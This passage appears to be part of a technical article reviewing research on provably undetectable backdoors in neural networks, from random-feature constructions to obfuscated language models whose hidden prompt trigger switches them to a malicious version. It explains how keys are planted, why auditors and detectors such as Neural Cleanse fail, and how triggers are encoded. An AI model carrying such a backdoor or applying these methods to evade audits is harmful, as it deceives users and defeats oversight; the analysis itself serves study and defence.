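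A smaller trigger gives a weaker guarantee of undetectability, because the last step of the proof makes the key sparse. The trainer picks d^(1/c) of the d input positions at random, draws pancakes of that smaller dimension for them, and fills the other positions with ordinary random numbers. The guarantee depends on the hardness of lattice problems in d^(1/c) dimensions, and the trigger changes the same number of input values. With a million input values and c = 2, that is 1,000 dimensions, about the size that encryption standards use. With c = 4 it is 32, and an ordinary computer can solve lattice problems that small. The auditor would also have to find the secret positions, which could make the search much harder, but the proof does not rely on that difficulty. The theorem remains true for c = 4 because it describes what happens as d grows without limit.

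### A variance spike in a ReLU network

The second construction uses ReLUs in place of cosines. Each feature is ReLU(g·x), with g again drawn from the bell curve. The model averages the features and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold that the trainer sets using the data. In the conference version of the paper, Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction "preliminary" and only sketch the proof that the trigger works.

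The dishonest trainer picks a secret direction s of length 1 with only k non-zero entries, then draws each g with the ordinary variance of 1 in every direction except s, where the variance is 1 + θ. The key-holder adds λs to the input, with λ larger than 1/θ, which spreads out the values entering the ReLUs. Since ReLUs keep positive values and set negative values to zero, their average output rises above the threshold. The key-holder can use this backdoor to turn "hostile" into "friendly" but not the reverse.

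For example, with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 features, k = 100, θ = 0.2 and λ = 6, the average feature is about 0.40 for a normal input of length 1 and about 2.65 for a trigger. But a change of the same length as the trigger's in any other direction would raise the average to about 2.43, because a longer input makes the inner products larger. The key accounts only for the increase from 2.43 to 2.65. In this form, the construction is better evidence that a trainer can hide a pattern in a ReLU layer than that the pattern gives its owner much power.

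To find the backdoor, an auditor would have to solve a detection problem called sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Here, the auditor must decide whether a set of samples is ordinary bell-curve noise or has extra variance along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. If 100 of the direction's 10,000 entries were non-zero, trying every possible set of positions would mean checking more than 10²⁴¹ combinations.

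The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from the planted-clique problem. In a random graph of 10,000 points, where each pair is connected with probability ½, the largest clique (a group of points that are all connected to each other) will have about 20 members. Someone may have secretly picked 50 points and connected them all to each other. An exhaustive search would reveal whether this had happened, but no known efficient algorithm can reliably tell when the planted clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of points, here 100. Researchers have shown how to convert such graphs into samples for sparse PCA, so that a clique becomes a direction of extra variance. An efficient detector for the extra variance would therefore also detect the clique.

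This is a weaker foundation than lattices. The planted-clique assumption is about random graphs, and nobody has shown that solving those would also solve the hardest cases of some other well-studied problem. (The two assumptions are easy to mix up. Choudhary and colleagues write that both white-box constructions of 2022 rest on sparse PCA, but the original paper bases the cosine construction on CLWE.)

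The auditor's advantage is also larger. Under the sparse PCA assumption as Choudhary and colleagues state it, the advantage tends to zero as the input grows, but it need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. For instance, the auditor in the example above can square all 100 million first-layer weights and add them up. An honest network gives a total of about 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000, and the spike raises the expected total by 2,000. An auditor who guesses "backdoor" whenever the total is on the high side will be right about 53% of the time, an advantage of roughly 0.06. The test is of little use on one model, but the advantage would accumulate over many. The trainer can shrink the advantage by choosing a smaller θ, but can't make θ negligible, because λ must exceed 1/θ and the trigger would become enormous.

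A very sparse key is easier to find. If the trainer used only 10 positions and θ = 1, the variance of the weights at each of those positions would be about 1.1 instead of 1. With 10,000 features, that increase is seven standard deviations, and an auditor would see it by computing the variance at each position. Choudhary and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring θ to be small compared with k√(log d / m). The appendix to the 2022 paper requires only that θ stay below some constant, which appears to allow spikes that this test would catch.

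### Honest data, honest code, dishonest random numbers

In both constructions, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data, but a dishonest trainer could supply a valid proof for a backdoored model.

Publishing the random numbers would not help either. The auditor already has them, since they are the weights of the first layer, but it needs to know how the trainer chose them. If the armed force in the vehicle example read the contractor's code, inspected every training image and repeated the whole training run with the recorded random numbers, it would reproduce the delivered file exactly, including the backdoor. In the cosine case, the random numbers would also pass statistical tests, because any efficient test that failed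 them would solve CLWE.

The plotters therefore might not need anyone on the contractor's training team. Control of the routine that draws the first layer would be enough, and that routine might come from an outside software library. The 2022 paper cites a similar case from cryptography, the suspected backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator in a US government standard. The suspicion became a public issue after Edward Snowden's disclosures. To rule out this kind of tampering, a buyer would have to certify the source of the random numbers as well as the data and the code.

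### One trigger gives away the key

The owner of the signature backdoor can hand out triggers without revealing how to make more. With the cosine backdoor, every trigger is an ordinary input plus the same key, so anyone who has both the clean and triggered versions of a single image can subtract one from the other to get the key. They can then add the key to any other image to flip its label. They can also undo a trigger by adding the key a second time, which shifts every feature by another half cycle and restores the original answer.

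The same subtraction would let an auditor prove tampering. With the key, the auditor computes g·key for every feature. In a backdoored network, nearly all the fractional parts would fall within 0.01 of one half, compared with about 2% in an honest network, where they would be spread evenly. No efficient auditor can find the key from the weights, but an auditor can check a key that somebody else has revealed in moments. In the ReLU example, an auditor who recovered the secret direction would measure a variance of about 1.2 in the weights along it instead of 1, a difference of 14 standard deviations.

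To catch plotters this way, the armed force would have to keep two records of each image, one as the camera captured it and one as the model received it. Plotters who knew about the records would have good reason to save the backdoor for a single occasion.

### What the key adds for its owner

A backdoor should let its owner do something that others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the 2022 paper does not analyse how well an attacker without the key could do against its white-box constructions. They also report an observation, credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key to the cosine backdoor can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key supplies. The cosine backdoor scores below one on the measure of strength that Bogdanov and colleagues use, where a score above one means that the key gives its holder an advantage.

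The formula for the features suggests one way this can happen. Changing the input by a length of 1 in a random direction typically shifts g·x by about 1, which is a full cycle, and the shift differs from feature to feature. This scrambles the features, so the sign of their weighted sum becomes nearly random. An attacker who can run the model would probably need only a few tries to get the other label. By comparison, the key always has a length of at least 2, and in the table above its length was between 11 and 63.

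This also weakens the 2022 paper's claim that a trigger needs a much smaller change than an ordinary adversarial example. The claim relies on a geometric argument that almost every input has a mistake within about √d of it. That argument doesn't rule out much closer mistakes, and cosine networks evidently have them.

The proof of undetectability still holds, because it concerns only whether an auditor can tell the two kinds of network apart, not what attackers can do without the key. An efficient search that found adversarial examples much more often in backdoored networks than in honest ones would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient search that works on backdoored cosine networks must therefore work about as often on honest ones, so a buyer should not treat those as robust either.

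Goldwasser and colleagues argue more broadly that if honest training gave perfectly robust models, an undetectable backdoor in that training would rule out any efficient and fully reliable test of robustness. Such a test would distinguish the honest models from the backdoored ones by passing the first and failing the second. The reasoning is valid, but cosine networks are not an example of it if the honest ones are not robust to changes of this size.

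The key-holder still has some practical advantages. The same prepared change works on practically every image, so an accomplice in the field could apply it without having a copy of the model or testing it first. An attacker without the key would have to run the model or study its weights to find a change that worked for each image. However, the cosine key only reverses the model's answer, so an accomplice who wanted a truck labelled friendly would need to be confident that the model would otherwise have called it hostile.

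### One layer of untrained weights

The constructions cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their initial random values. A modern vehicle classifier has many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. Those adjustments would disturb the cosine backdoor, which works only if g·key stays close to a half-integer for nearly every feature. With a key of length 63, moving g by 0.01 along the key's direction shifts the feature by 0.63 of a cycle, more than enough to spoil the flip. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason. They left open whether an undetectable backdoor planted in a network's initial random weights could survive training.

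## Extending the proofs to deep networks

Three papers from 2026 plant hidden patterns in deep networks, and each gets around the problem of training in a different way. Their guarantees get weaker as the networks get more realistic. Bogdanov and colleagues keep the first layer at its random starting values and let training change everything after it. Choudhary and colleagues plant their backdoor once training has finished. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) also plants its backdoor after training, using patterns that training has already put into the weights.

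### A guarantee that holds against unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues use the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models to measure how well their backdoor is hidden. For two distributions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time differ by 0.1 on heads and by 0.1 on tails, so their total variation distance is 0.1. Someone who sees one toss and guesses which coin produced it can be right at most 55% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.1 in the guessing game. The largest possible advantage always equals the total variation distance, so the distance between honest and backdoored models is the largest advantage that any auditor can have with one model, however much computing power it uses.

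The result covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers from the bell curve, which training never changes. It turns the n numbers of the input into a smaller number m of features.
- The remaining layers can't stretch or squeeze differences too much. Similar lists of features must give similar outputs, and very different lists must give very different outputs.
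- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as brightness values from 0 to 255.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that none of this is unusual. Random compressing layers are a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs, and researchers have previously limited stretching to make networks more robust. But the second constraint rules out ordinary ReLUs, which turn every negative number into zero and so can give different inputs the same output. It allows "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. It also rules out most classifiers, because their last layer squeezes many features into a few labels.

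The backdoor key is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer picks it at random and draws the first layer so that the key's inner product with every row of the table is almost zero. To make a trigger, the key-holder adds the key, or a multiple of it, to the input. This changes every number in the input but barely changes the features, so the output also stays almost the same.

The signature and cosine backdoors change the output completely with a slight change to the input, whereas this one makes the model treat two distant inputs as nearly the same. Suppose the armed force uses a network to compare today's image of a site with yesterday's and raise an alarm if they differ. Plotters with the key could alter an image without setting off the alarm. The alteration would have to follow the key's pattern, which looks like random noise, so they couldn't use it to erase a truck.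 The theorem also gives them no way to choose a label. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could get stronger kinds of control in the same way.

### How strong the backdoor is

Backdoor strength is one gap between outputs divided by another. The first is the smallest gap that any efficient attacker without the key can achieve with two different inputs of their choice. The second is the largest gap, across all inputs, that the key-holder gets by adding the key to an input. A strength of 1,000 means that the key-holder's two outputs are always at least 1,000 times closer together than any such attacker's.

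Finding a key from the weights is a harder version of the puzzle of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal totals. Each entry of the key, +1 or −1, assigns one number to a group. For 20 random numbers from the bell curve, there are about a million ways to assign the signs, and the best one typically leaves a difference of about 0.00001. A computer can try them all, but each extra number doubles the work. In the network, one assignment has to balance m lists of n numbers at once. Some assignments bring every difference down to roughly 2^(−n/m), but no known efficient method comes close to finding them, and none can if the lattice problems behind LWE are hard.

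Theorem 7 says that every efficient training procedure for such networks has a dishonest version, which differs only in how it draws the first layer. The total variation distance between their models is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The strength of the backdoor is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. Compressing the input more therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

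Corollary 3 applies this to networks with √n features and n^(1/4) layers. For an input of a million numbers, that means 1,000 features and about 32 layers. The distance is around 0.03, and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹. The later layers remove much of this strength. Leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.01 can reduce it by a factor of 10⁶³. The corollary also allows each layer to stretch some directions about 59,000 times more than others, which can reduce it by another factor of 10¹⁴⁶. Ignoring constants, the strength would still be more than 10⁸⁵.

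That figure assumes weights with far more digits than real networks store. In the common 32-bit format, rounding alone would shift each feature by about 10⁻⁵ when the key-holder adds the key. This is still much smaller than the shift of about 1 that anyone can cause by changing one input number by one, so the backdoor would survive in a much weaker form. Rounding wouldn't help an auditor, who could already have rounded the weights.

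A distance of 0.03 leaves room for a small advantage, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that adding up the squared first-layer weights, as in the test on the ReLU network, gives a comparable one. The total for a backdoored model is slightly too low on average, because the trainer has removed almost all the variation along one direction. In the example, the expected total is a billion, the shortfall is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 45,000, so an auditor using this test will be right about 50.4% of the time. The auditor would need about 8,000 backdoored models from the same source for the average shortfall to reach two standard deviations of that average. Theorem 7 implies that no other test can do much better on a single model.

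### A backdoor that consists in knowing a secret

Honest and backdoored networks can be this similar only because honest networks also have working keys. For a typical first layer, the number of keys that balance all the rows grows exponentially with m. The dishonest trainer knows one only because they chose it before choosing the weights.

Choosing in this order makes some first layers slightly more likely than in honest training, because a layer with twice as many working keys comes up twice as often relative to its honest probability. Most of the proof shows that the number of working keys hardly varies between honest first layers, so the order of choosing has almost no effect on the distribution of the weights.

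Whether a model has this backdoor therefore depends on whether someone has the key, not on the model's weights. Two armed forces could receive identical files, one from an honest contractor and the other from a contractor working with plotters. Only the second force would have reason to worry, because someone has the key to its model, but no examination of the file could show which contractor supplied it.

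An investigator would have to look for evidence outside the file. A working key on a suspect's computer would be strong evidence that somebody had tampered with the first layer, because nobody could have computed the key from the weights if the lattice assumptions hold. To check the key, the investigator would run the model on an input of zeros and then on the key, and the two outputs should be nearly the same. An honest trainer might keep a key to prove authorship, so having one would not by itself prove bad intent. As with the cosine backdoor, anyone who had a trigger and the original image could subtract one from the other to get the key.

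### What the experiments add

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small version using Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network produces embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar pictures, because a classifier would break the second constraint. A simple classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, while purely linear models reach at most 84%, so networks that meet the constraints can still learn something useful. To keep the altered pixels within the allowed range, the researchers made the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot changed its embedding much less than replacing the picture with one of a different ankle boot did.

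The theorem guarantees little for a network of this size. With 784 inputs and 256 features, √(m/n) is 0.57, and an auditor would be right about 58% of the time just by adding up the squared weights. The factor 2^(n/m) is about 8, and dividing it by √(nm) brings the guaranteed strength below one. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the network as a proof of concept and leave its actual total variation distance to future work.

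They also tested how hard it is to find collisions (pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs) without the key. They used a single random layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 features. The planted key left a gap of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ between the outputs, while the best of three search methods left gaps of 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on layers with up to 50 inputs. LLL will find a planted key if the trainer has made the gap too small, but it failed when the gap was above a limit that shrinks exponentially as m grows.

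The gaps in these tests are much smaller than Theorem 7 allows. Based on the formula in its proof, the estimated probability that an honest layer with 100 inputs and 10 features would have a key this good is below 10⁻⁶⁰. An auditor with unlimited computing power who found such a key would know that somebody had planted it. In this range, the backdoor is therefore a feature of the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee fails here. They think efficient auditors would plausibly still see no difference, but they have no proof. A standard statistical test found nothing odd about the weights in a backdoored layer, but it checked only whether each row followed a bell curve, not whether there was a hidden direction.

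### A signal under added noise

Choudhary and colleagues work with the kinds of image classifier used in practice. These have an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head of one or more layers, which turns the features into a label. The attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a signal and random noise to weights in the head. The signal lies along a secret sparse direction and pushes the output towards a chosen label whenever the features shift that way. The noise is added in all directions and hides the signal. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that shifts the encoder's features along the secret direction.

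The theorem compares these models with copies of the same classifier that contain the noise but no signal. It states that telling the two apart is as hard as sparse PCA, provided that the signal is weak enough relative to the noise. How well the backdoor works is a separate question, which Choudhary and colleagues answered mainly by experiment. They tested three networks, a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). Each learned three collections of images, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent:

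| Images | Network | Accuracy before planting | Accuracy after planting | Triggers that worked | Triggers that worked after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
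| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The paper reports an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but its own results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The Vision Transformer lost the least accuracy. On traffic signs, the triggers' success rate varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. An attacker could try several secret directions and keep the best, so the averages may understate the danger.

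Some of the triggers would have worked without a backdoor. When Choudhary and colleagues applied them to the clean classifiers, the small convolutional network for house numbers assigned the attacker's label to 28.6% of images, and the Vision Transformer for CIFAR-10 to 18.6%. In the other seven cases, the figure was below 12%.

For the last column of the table, the researchers retrained the head on a few hundred clean images for 20 passes. This nearly removed the backdoor in two cases and had almost no effect in three. Accuracy recovered quickly either way, so a recovery does not show a buyer that the repair succeeded. After one pass, the small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 went from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original 80.2%, while more than 99% of triggers still worked.

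The researchers also ran three existing detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies without backdoors for each of the nine combinations. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. With so few models, random guessing would often appear to give an advantage of this size. In six of the 27 comparisons, the detector flagged more clean copies than backdoored models. FeatureRE mostly flagged every model or none. UNICORN was the only partial exception to these weak results, with an advantage of 0.50 in two combinations. In one of them, the ResNet-18 models for house numbers, it flagged 90% of the backdoored models and 40% of the clean copies.

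### Whether the noisy copies are a fair comparison

Eggen and colleagues object that this theorem uses noisy copies of the original classifier as its clean reference instead of the original itself, and that ordinary training would not produce such copies. Choudhary and colleagues rely on the argument that a sound detector must pass the copies if they give the same label as the original on every input.

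The phrase "on every input" matters because a backdoor may affect only a tiny share of possible inputs. The proof that noise leaves the labels unchanged covers inputs that the original network classifies by a clear margin. It assumes that nearly all ordinary images meet this condition, but triggers are not ordinary images. In the tests, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. For the small convolutional network, the condition in the proof held for only 77% to 88% of images, although the labels agreed far more often.

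Still, random noise seems unlikely to plant a working backdoor. The attacker's triggers succeeded about as often on the noisy copies as on the originals, which suggests that it didn't. The copies are therefore a fair reference for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but not for a buyer who can refuse models with unexplained noise.

Eggen and colleagues' second objection is that the proof relies on ReLUs, whereas many modern networks use smoother units. This is less damaging than the first objection, because although the proof uses ReLUs to show that the signal passes from one layer of the head to the next, how hard the signal is to find depends only on how the attacker changed the weights. The Vision Transformer in the experiments has a single-layer head, so the signal doesn't have to pass through any further units, and the triggers worked well on it.

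### Whether the theorem covers networks of this size

The strength of the signal is a more serious problem. The theorem requires the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's variance to stay well below a threshold that depends on the size of the layer. According to the appendix of Choudhary and colleagues, the ratio in the tested networks was hundreds of times the threshold, and in some cases more than a thousand times. They point out that the ratio did not grow with layer size across their three networks, which is compatible with a condition about what happens as layers grow without limit. But three networks of different designs can't establish a trend, and even an established trend would not show that the theorem applies at the particular size of the network a buyer receives.

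One simple test is to measure accuracy. The noisy copies scored within 0.24 points of the originals in every case, but the backdoored ResNet-18 models for house numbers averaged 85.2%, against 94.3% for the clean ones. The clean models' scores varied by only about 0.3 points, so an auditor who had labelled images and knew what accuracy to expect would probably catch most of the backdoored models without any special tool. This test would not work on the Vision Transformer for CIFAR-10, which lost only 0.2 points.

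The other test requires the original classifier, which an auditor might have if the contractor had adapted a public model. The auditor would subtract the original weights from the delivered ones and look at the differences. The proof treats the original weights as known, so it is meant to cover this case. For ResNet-18, however, the reported ratios imply that the sum of squared differences in a backdoored head would average at least 19 times what noise alone would produce. About 95% of that total would lie along a single direction, so an auditor would be very unlikely to miss it.

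Without the original, the auditor would have to find the signal among weights that training has already made irregular. The three detectors failed at this, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a better one would fail at these sizes. A trainer could make the theorem apply by weakening the signal, but Choudhary and colleagues do not report whether the triggers would still work if the signal were hundreds of times weaker.

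Some steps of the proof are also incomplete. It shows that independent random samples with a hidden direction are hard to detect, but the attack assigns the strongest sample to the label that the attacker wants. When the head has several layers, the secret direction in each layer depends on random numbers used in the previous layer. The paper argues that an auditor could not recover the later direction from the earlier layer, but a proof of undetectability would also have to rule out every other way of exploiting the connection between layers.

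### Directions that the network has already learned

The 2022 constructions hide a pattern along a random direction, whereas Eggen and colleagues choose a direction that the network already uses. A network that can tell hostile trucks from friendly ones must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal features leads from one group to the other. Eggen and colleagues estimate such a direction from sample images, keep only its largest entries to make it sparse, and strengthen the network's response along it. The trigger is a change to the image that pushes its features in that direction until the label flips. Only the output layer's weights differ from the clean network's.

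They tested this on a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using both everyday photographs and medical images. They report consistently high success rates and negligible loss of accuracy. They also tried five defences: removing inactive units and then retraining, limiting the size of the weights, adding noise to the weights, and two methods that try to reconstruct the trigger. None neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

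These results are all measurements and do not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. Eggen and colleagues show that detecting it amounts to deciding which of two distributions a set of weights came from, and they conjecture that this is intractable in practice because both distributions are unknown. The hardness of sparse PCA does not prove the conjecture, because it concerns independent random numbers with a random hidden direction. Trained weights are not independent, and the direction here depends on what the network has learned.

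The conjecture also assumes that the auditor has no clean model and no way to know what clean models look like, as is the case for a customer who leaves everything to an outside trainer. An armed force that owned the training data could, at a cost, train some networks of its own and measure how strongly they respond along directions like this one. The 2022 guessing game always allows the auditor to do this, so Eggen and colleagues conjecture a weaker form of undetectability than the earlier constructions achieve.

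Eggen and colleagues conclude that an attacker need not plant a backdoor channel, because every trained network already contains directions that can be exploited. Bogdanov and colleagues also find that honest networks contain keys for attacking them, but nobody can find such a key efficiently, so a person who has one almost certainly planted it. The directions that Eggen and colleagues describe can be estimated by anyone with access to a network's internal features and sample images of the two classes that a direction separates. Until somebody strengthens the network's response to such a direction, it is closer to an ordinary adversarial weakness than to a backdoor.

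## Obfuscated models and language models

The deep networks in the 2026 papers all process images. A planted allegiance would be more useful in a language model that summarises intelligence reports or drafts orders. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Plotters with the key to a backdoored language model could change everything it writes in answer to a prompt that contains the trigger, rather than only turning "hostile" into "friendly".

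Kalavasis and colleagues prove the most general white-box result for either kind of model. They show that a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in practically any trained network, including a language model, if honest trainers obfuscate their networks before delivery. The proof needs a kind of obfuscation that nobody can yet apply to a program anywhere near the size of a language model.

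### Two programs with the same behaviour

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) recounts that researchers proved no method can achieve this for all programs and, in the same work, defined a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation.

Suppose one program computes (x + y)² − (x − y)² and another computes 4xy. They return the same output for every input. For x = 3 and y = 2, the first computes 25 − 1 and the second 4 × 6, which both equal 24. Anyone who reads the code can tell the programs apart. After indistinguishability obfuscation, their outputs would stay the same, but no efficient observer could tell which original an obfuscated program came from, even with both originals at hand. The definition covers only programs of equal size, so the shorter one would first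 need padding with steps that do nothing.

A simpler way to hide the starting point would be to convert both programs to one standard form, here 4xy. Jain and colleagues use the same example with 16th powers, whose standard form has eight terms with coefficients as large as 22,880. With many variables, the standard form can be exponentially longer than the original, too long to write down. Indistinguishability obfuscation instead rewrites each program randomly. The two results differ, but no efficient observer can tell which program each came from.

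Researchers proposed the first mathematical candidate for this kind of obfuscation in 2013, and years of attacks and repairs followed. Jain and colleagues then gave a construction that rests on three assumptions with a longer history. The first is that solving linear equations is hard when a small fraction of them are wrong. The second is that a function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The third is that certain problems involving hidden exponents in groups built from elliptic curves are hard. A quantum computer could break this construction, so a buyer who kept an obfuscated model might be able to find its backdoor years later.

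### What obfuscation costs

Jain and colleagues left practical efficiency as an open problem. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) still write in a June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical".

With working code, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast about Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of all its outputs would fit on one line.

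Full obfuscation would probably require even more resources. Suegami's July 2025 slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, list three limitations of the team's prototype. It encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, lacked the step that turns a simpler form of obfuscation into the full one, and used settings that might be less secure than assumed.

*Diamond iO* removes one major source of delay. By its estimates, the step responsible becomes at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the obfuscated program's running time. Most of the remaining time goes on a kind of decryption that the new method still needs. If the improved step took one nanosecond, a single run would, by these figures, take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. The method also relies on newer assumptions, including one that the paper introduces. Jain and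 colleagues warn that many assumptions in earlier work on obfuscation turned out to be false.

The team expects progress. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) describe the missing pieces as "technically concrete" and believe that these would remove the prohibitive overhead if the assumptions hold. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscating at least 64 bits among its aims for 2026. Eight letters of plain text take 64 bits, whereas a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16,000. A language model also performs billions of multiplications for each token it writes.

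Kalavasis and colleagues suggest looking for practical versions of their backdoor that use heuristic obfuscation, which has no security proof. Such methods have a poor record. Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest received 97 heuristic obfuscations and that attackers broke all of them before the contest ended.

### How obfuscation hides a switch

In the pipeline that Kalavasis and colleagues call honest, the trainer trains a network by any method they like. The obfuscator works on Boolean circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT operations on bits, so the trainer converts the network into a circuit, obfuscates it, and converts the result back into a network.

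The first conversion keeps only the leading k binary digits of each input number. If changing the inputs by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount, this rounding shifts the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 100 and k = 20, that is about 0.0001. The honest network therefore works almost as well after obfuscation, although it may be far larger.

The dishonest trainer follows the same pipeline but adds a switch to the circuit before obfuscating it. As in the password model, a secret in the least significant digits of the input activates the switch. It isn't obvious that obfuscation will hide the switch, because the guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, and the backdoored program behaves differently from the honest one on inputs containing the secret.

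A pseudorandom generator closes the gap. It stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. If seeds have 128 bits and outputs have 256, there are 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so at most one string in 2¹²⁸ can be generated from a seed.

The proof compares the clean program with two versions that contain a switch. Both store a 256-bit string, and the switch turns on only if the input contains a seed from which a pseudorandom generator produces that string. In the dead-switch version, the string is truly random and almost certainly has no seed. Without a seed, the switch can never turn on, so this version behaves exactly like the clean program and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. In the live-switch version, the trainer computes the string from a seed and keeps the seed as part of the backdoor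 key. An auditor who could tell the live switch from the dead one could also tell the generator's output from random strings, which the proof assumes is infeasible. No efficient auditor can therefore tell the live-switch version from the clean program.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a standard hard puzzle could not replace the random string. Even if no algorithm can solve every puzzle of a given kind, an auditor might have the solution to the particular puzzle in the model. The proof requires puzzles that are hard on average when the trainer draws them at random, and pseudorandom generators provide these.

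Converting the obfuscated circuit into a network, the last step, cannot expose the backdoor, because an auditor who had the circuit could do the conversion themselves. For the same reason, an auditor gains nothing here from the fractional inputs that threatened the signature checker, since trying them is an efficient test and the proof covers all efficient tests.

If the backdoor relied on a seed alone, anyone who saw one trigger could copy the secret into other inputs. The classifier version therefore also requires a valid digital signature on the more significant digits of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues write that without obfuscation, anyone inspecting the network could read the secret signing key. But the circuit they describe contains only the public checking key, so obfuscation hides the backdoor and the signature scheme prevents forgery.

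They prove (Theorem 4.2) that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and the trigger can change each input number by as little as the trainer likes. Bogdanov and colleagues call obfuscation a "heavy cryptographic hammer" that turns black-box guarantees into white-box ones.

### From images to text

Text has no least significant digits, so the key-holder must hide the secret in a language model's prompt some other way. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the key-holder has a steganographic function, which can hide a string of bits in a prompt and later recover it. In their example, a correctly spelt word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1.

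A random 128-bit seed has about 64 ones, so a prompt that used this code would contain about 64 typos. The example only illustrates the principle, and more refined methods exist for hiding messages in text. But the formal definition requires only that the hidden bits can be recovered, not that the altered prompt looks natural or keeps its meaning. A clerk might therefore notice something odd about the trigger, even though the theorem guarantees that an auditor will not find the backdoor in the model.

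The delivered program contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It behaves like the honest model unless it is given the seed, in which case it behaves exactly like the malicious one. If a headquarters used the program to summarise reports, plotters could train the malicious model to leave out any sign of their troop movements. Since obfuscation hides only differences between programs of equal size, honest vendors would have to pad their models to the size of a backdoored program. This could roughly double the size of their models if the honest and malicious models shared few weights.

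The language-model version does not include signatures, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for future work. Someone who intercepted a trigger could at least reuse the prompt. If they also knew how to recover the hidden bits, they could put the seed into any prompt and gain the same control over the model as the plotters.

The guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable requires obfuscation only because the auditor has the model's weights. If the buyer has only black-box access, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a language model using ordinary cryptography and a way to encode the secret in a prompt.

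### Could the buyer refuse obfuscated models?

If an armed force required vendors to supply unobfuscated weights, the white-box theorem would not apply. This requirement would not burden an honest vendor at present, because nobody can obfuscate a language model in the way the theorem requires.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company could protect its secrets by obfuscating its models, because handing over the obfuscated files would reveal no more than answering queries would. That describes ideal obfuscation, which is impossible in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees less, so a vendor who insisted on it to protect secrets would have a weaker case than the paper suggests. A contract restricting who may see the weights could protect the same secrets.

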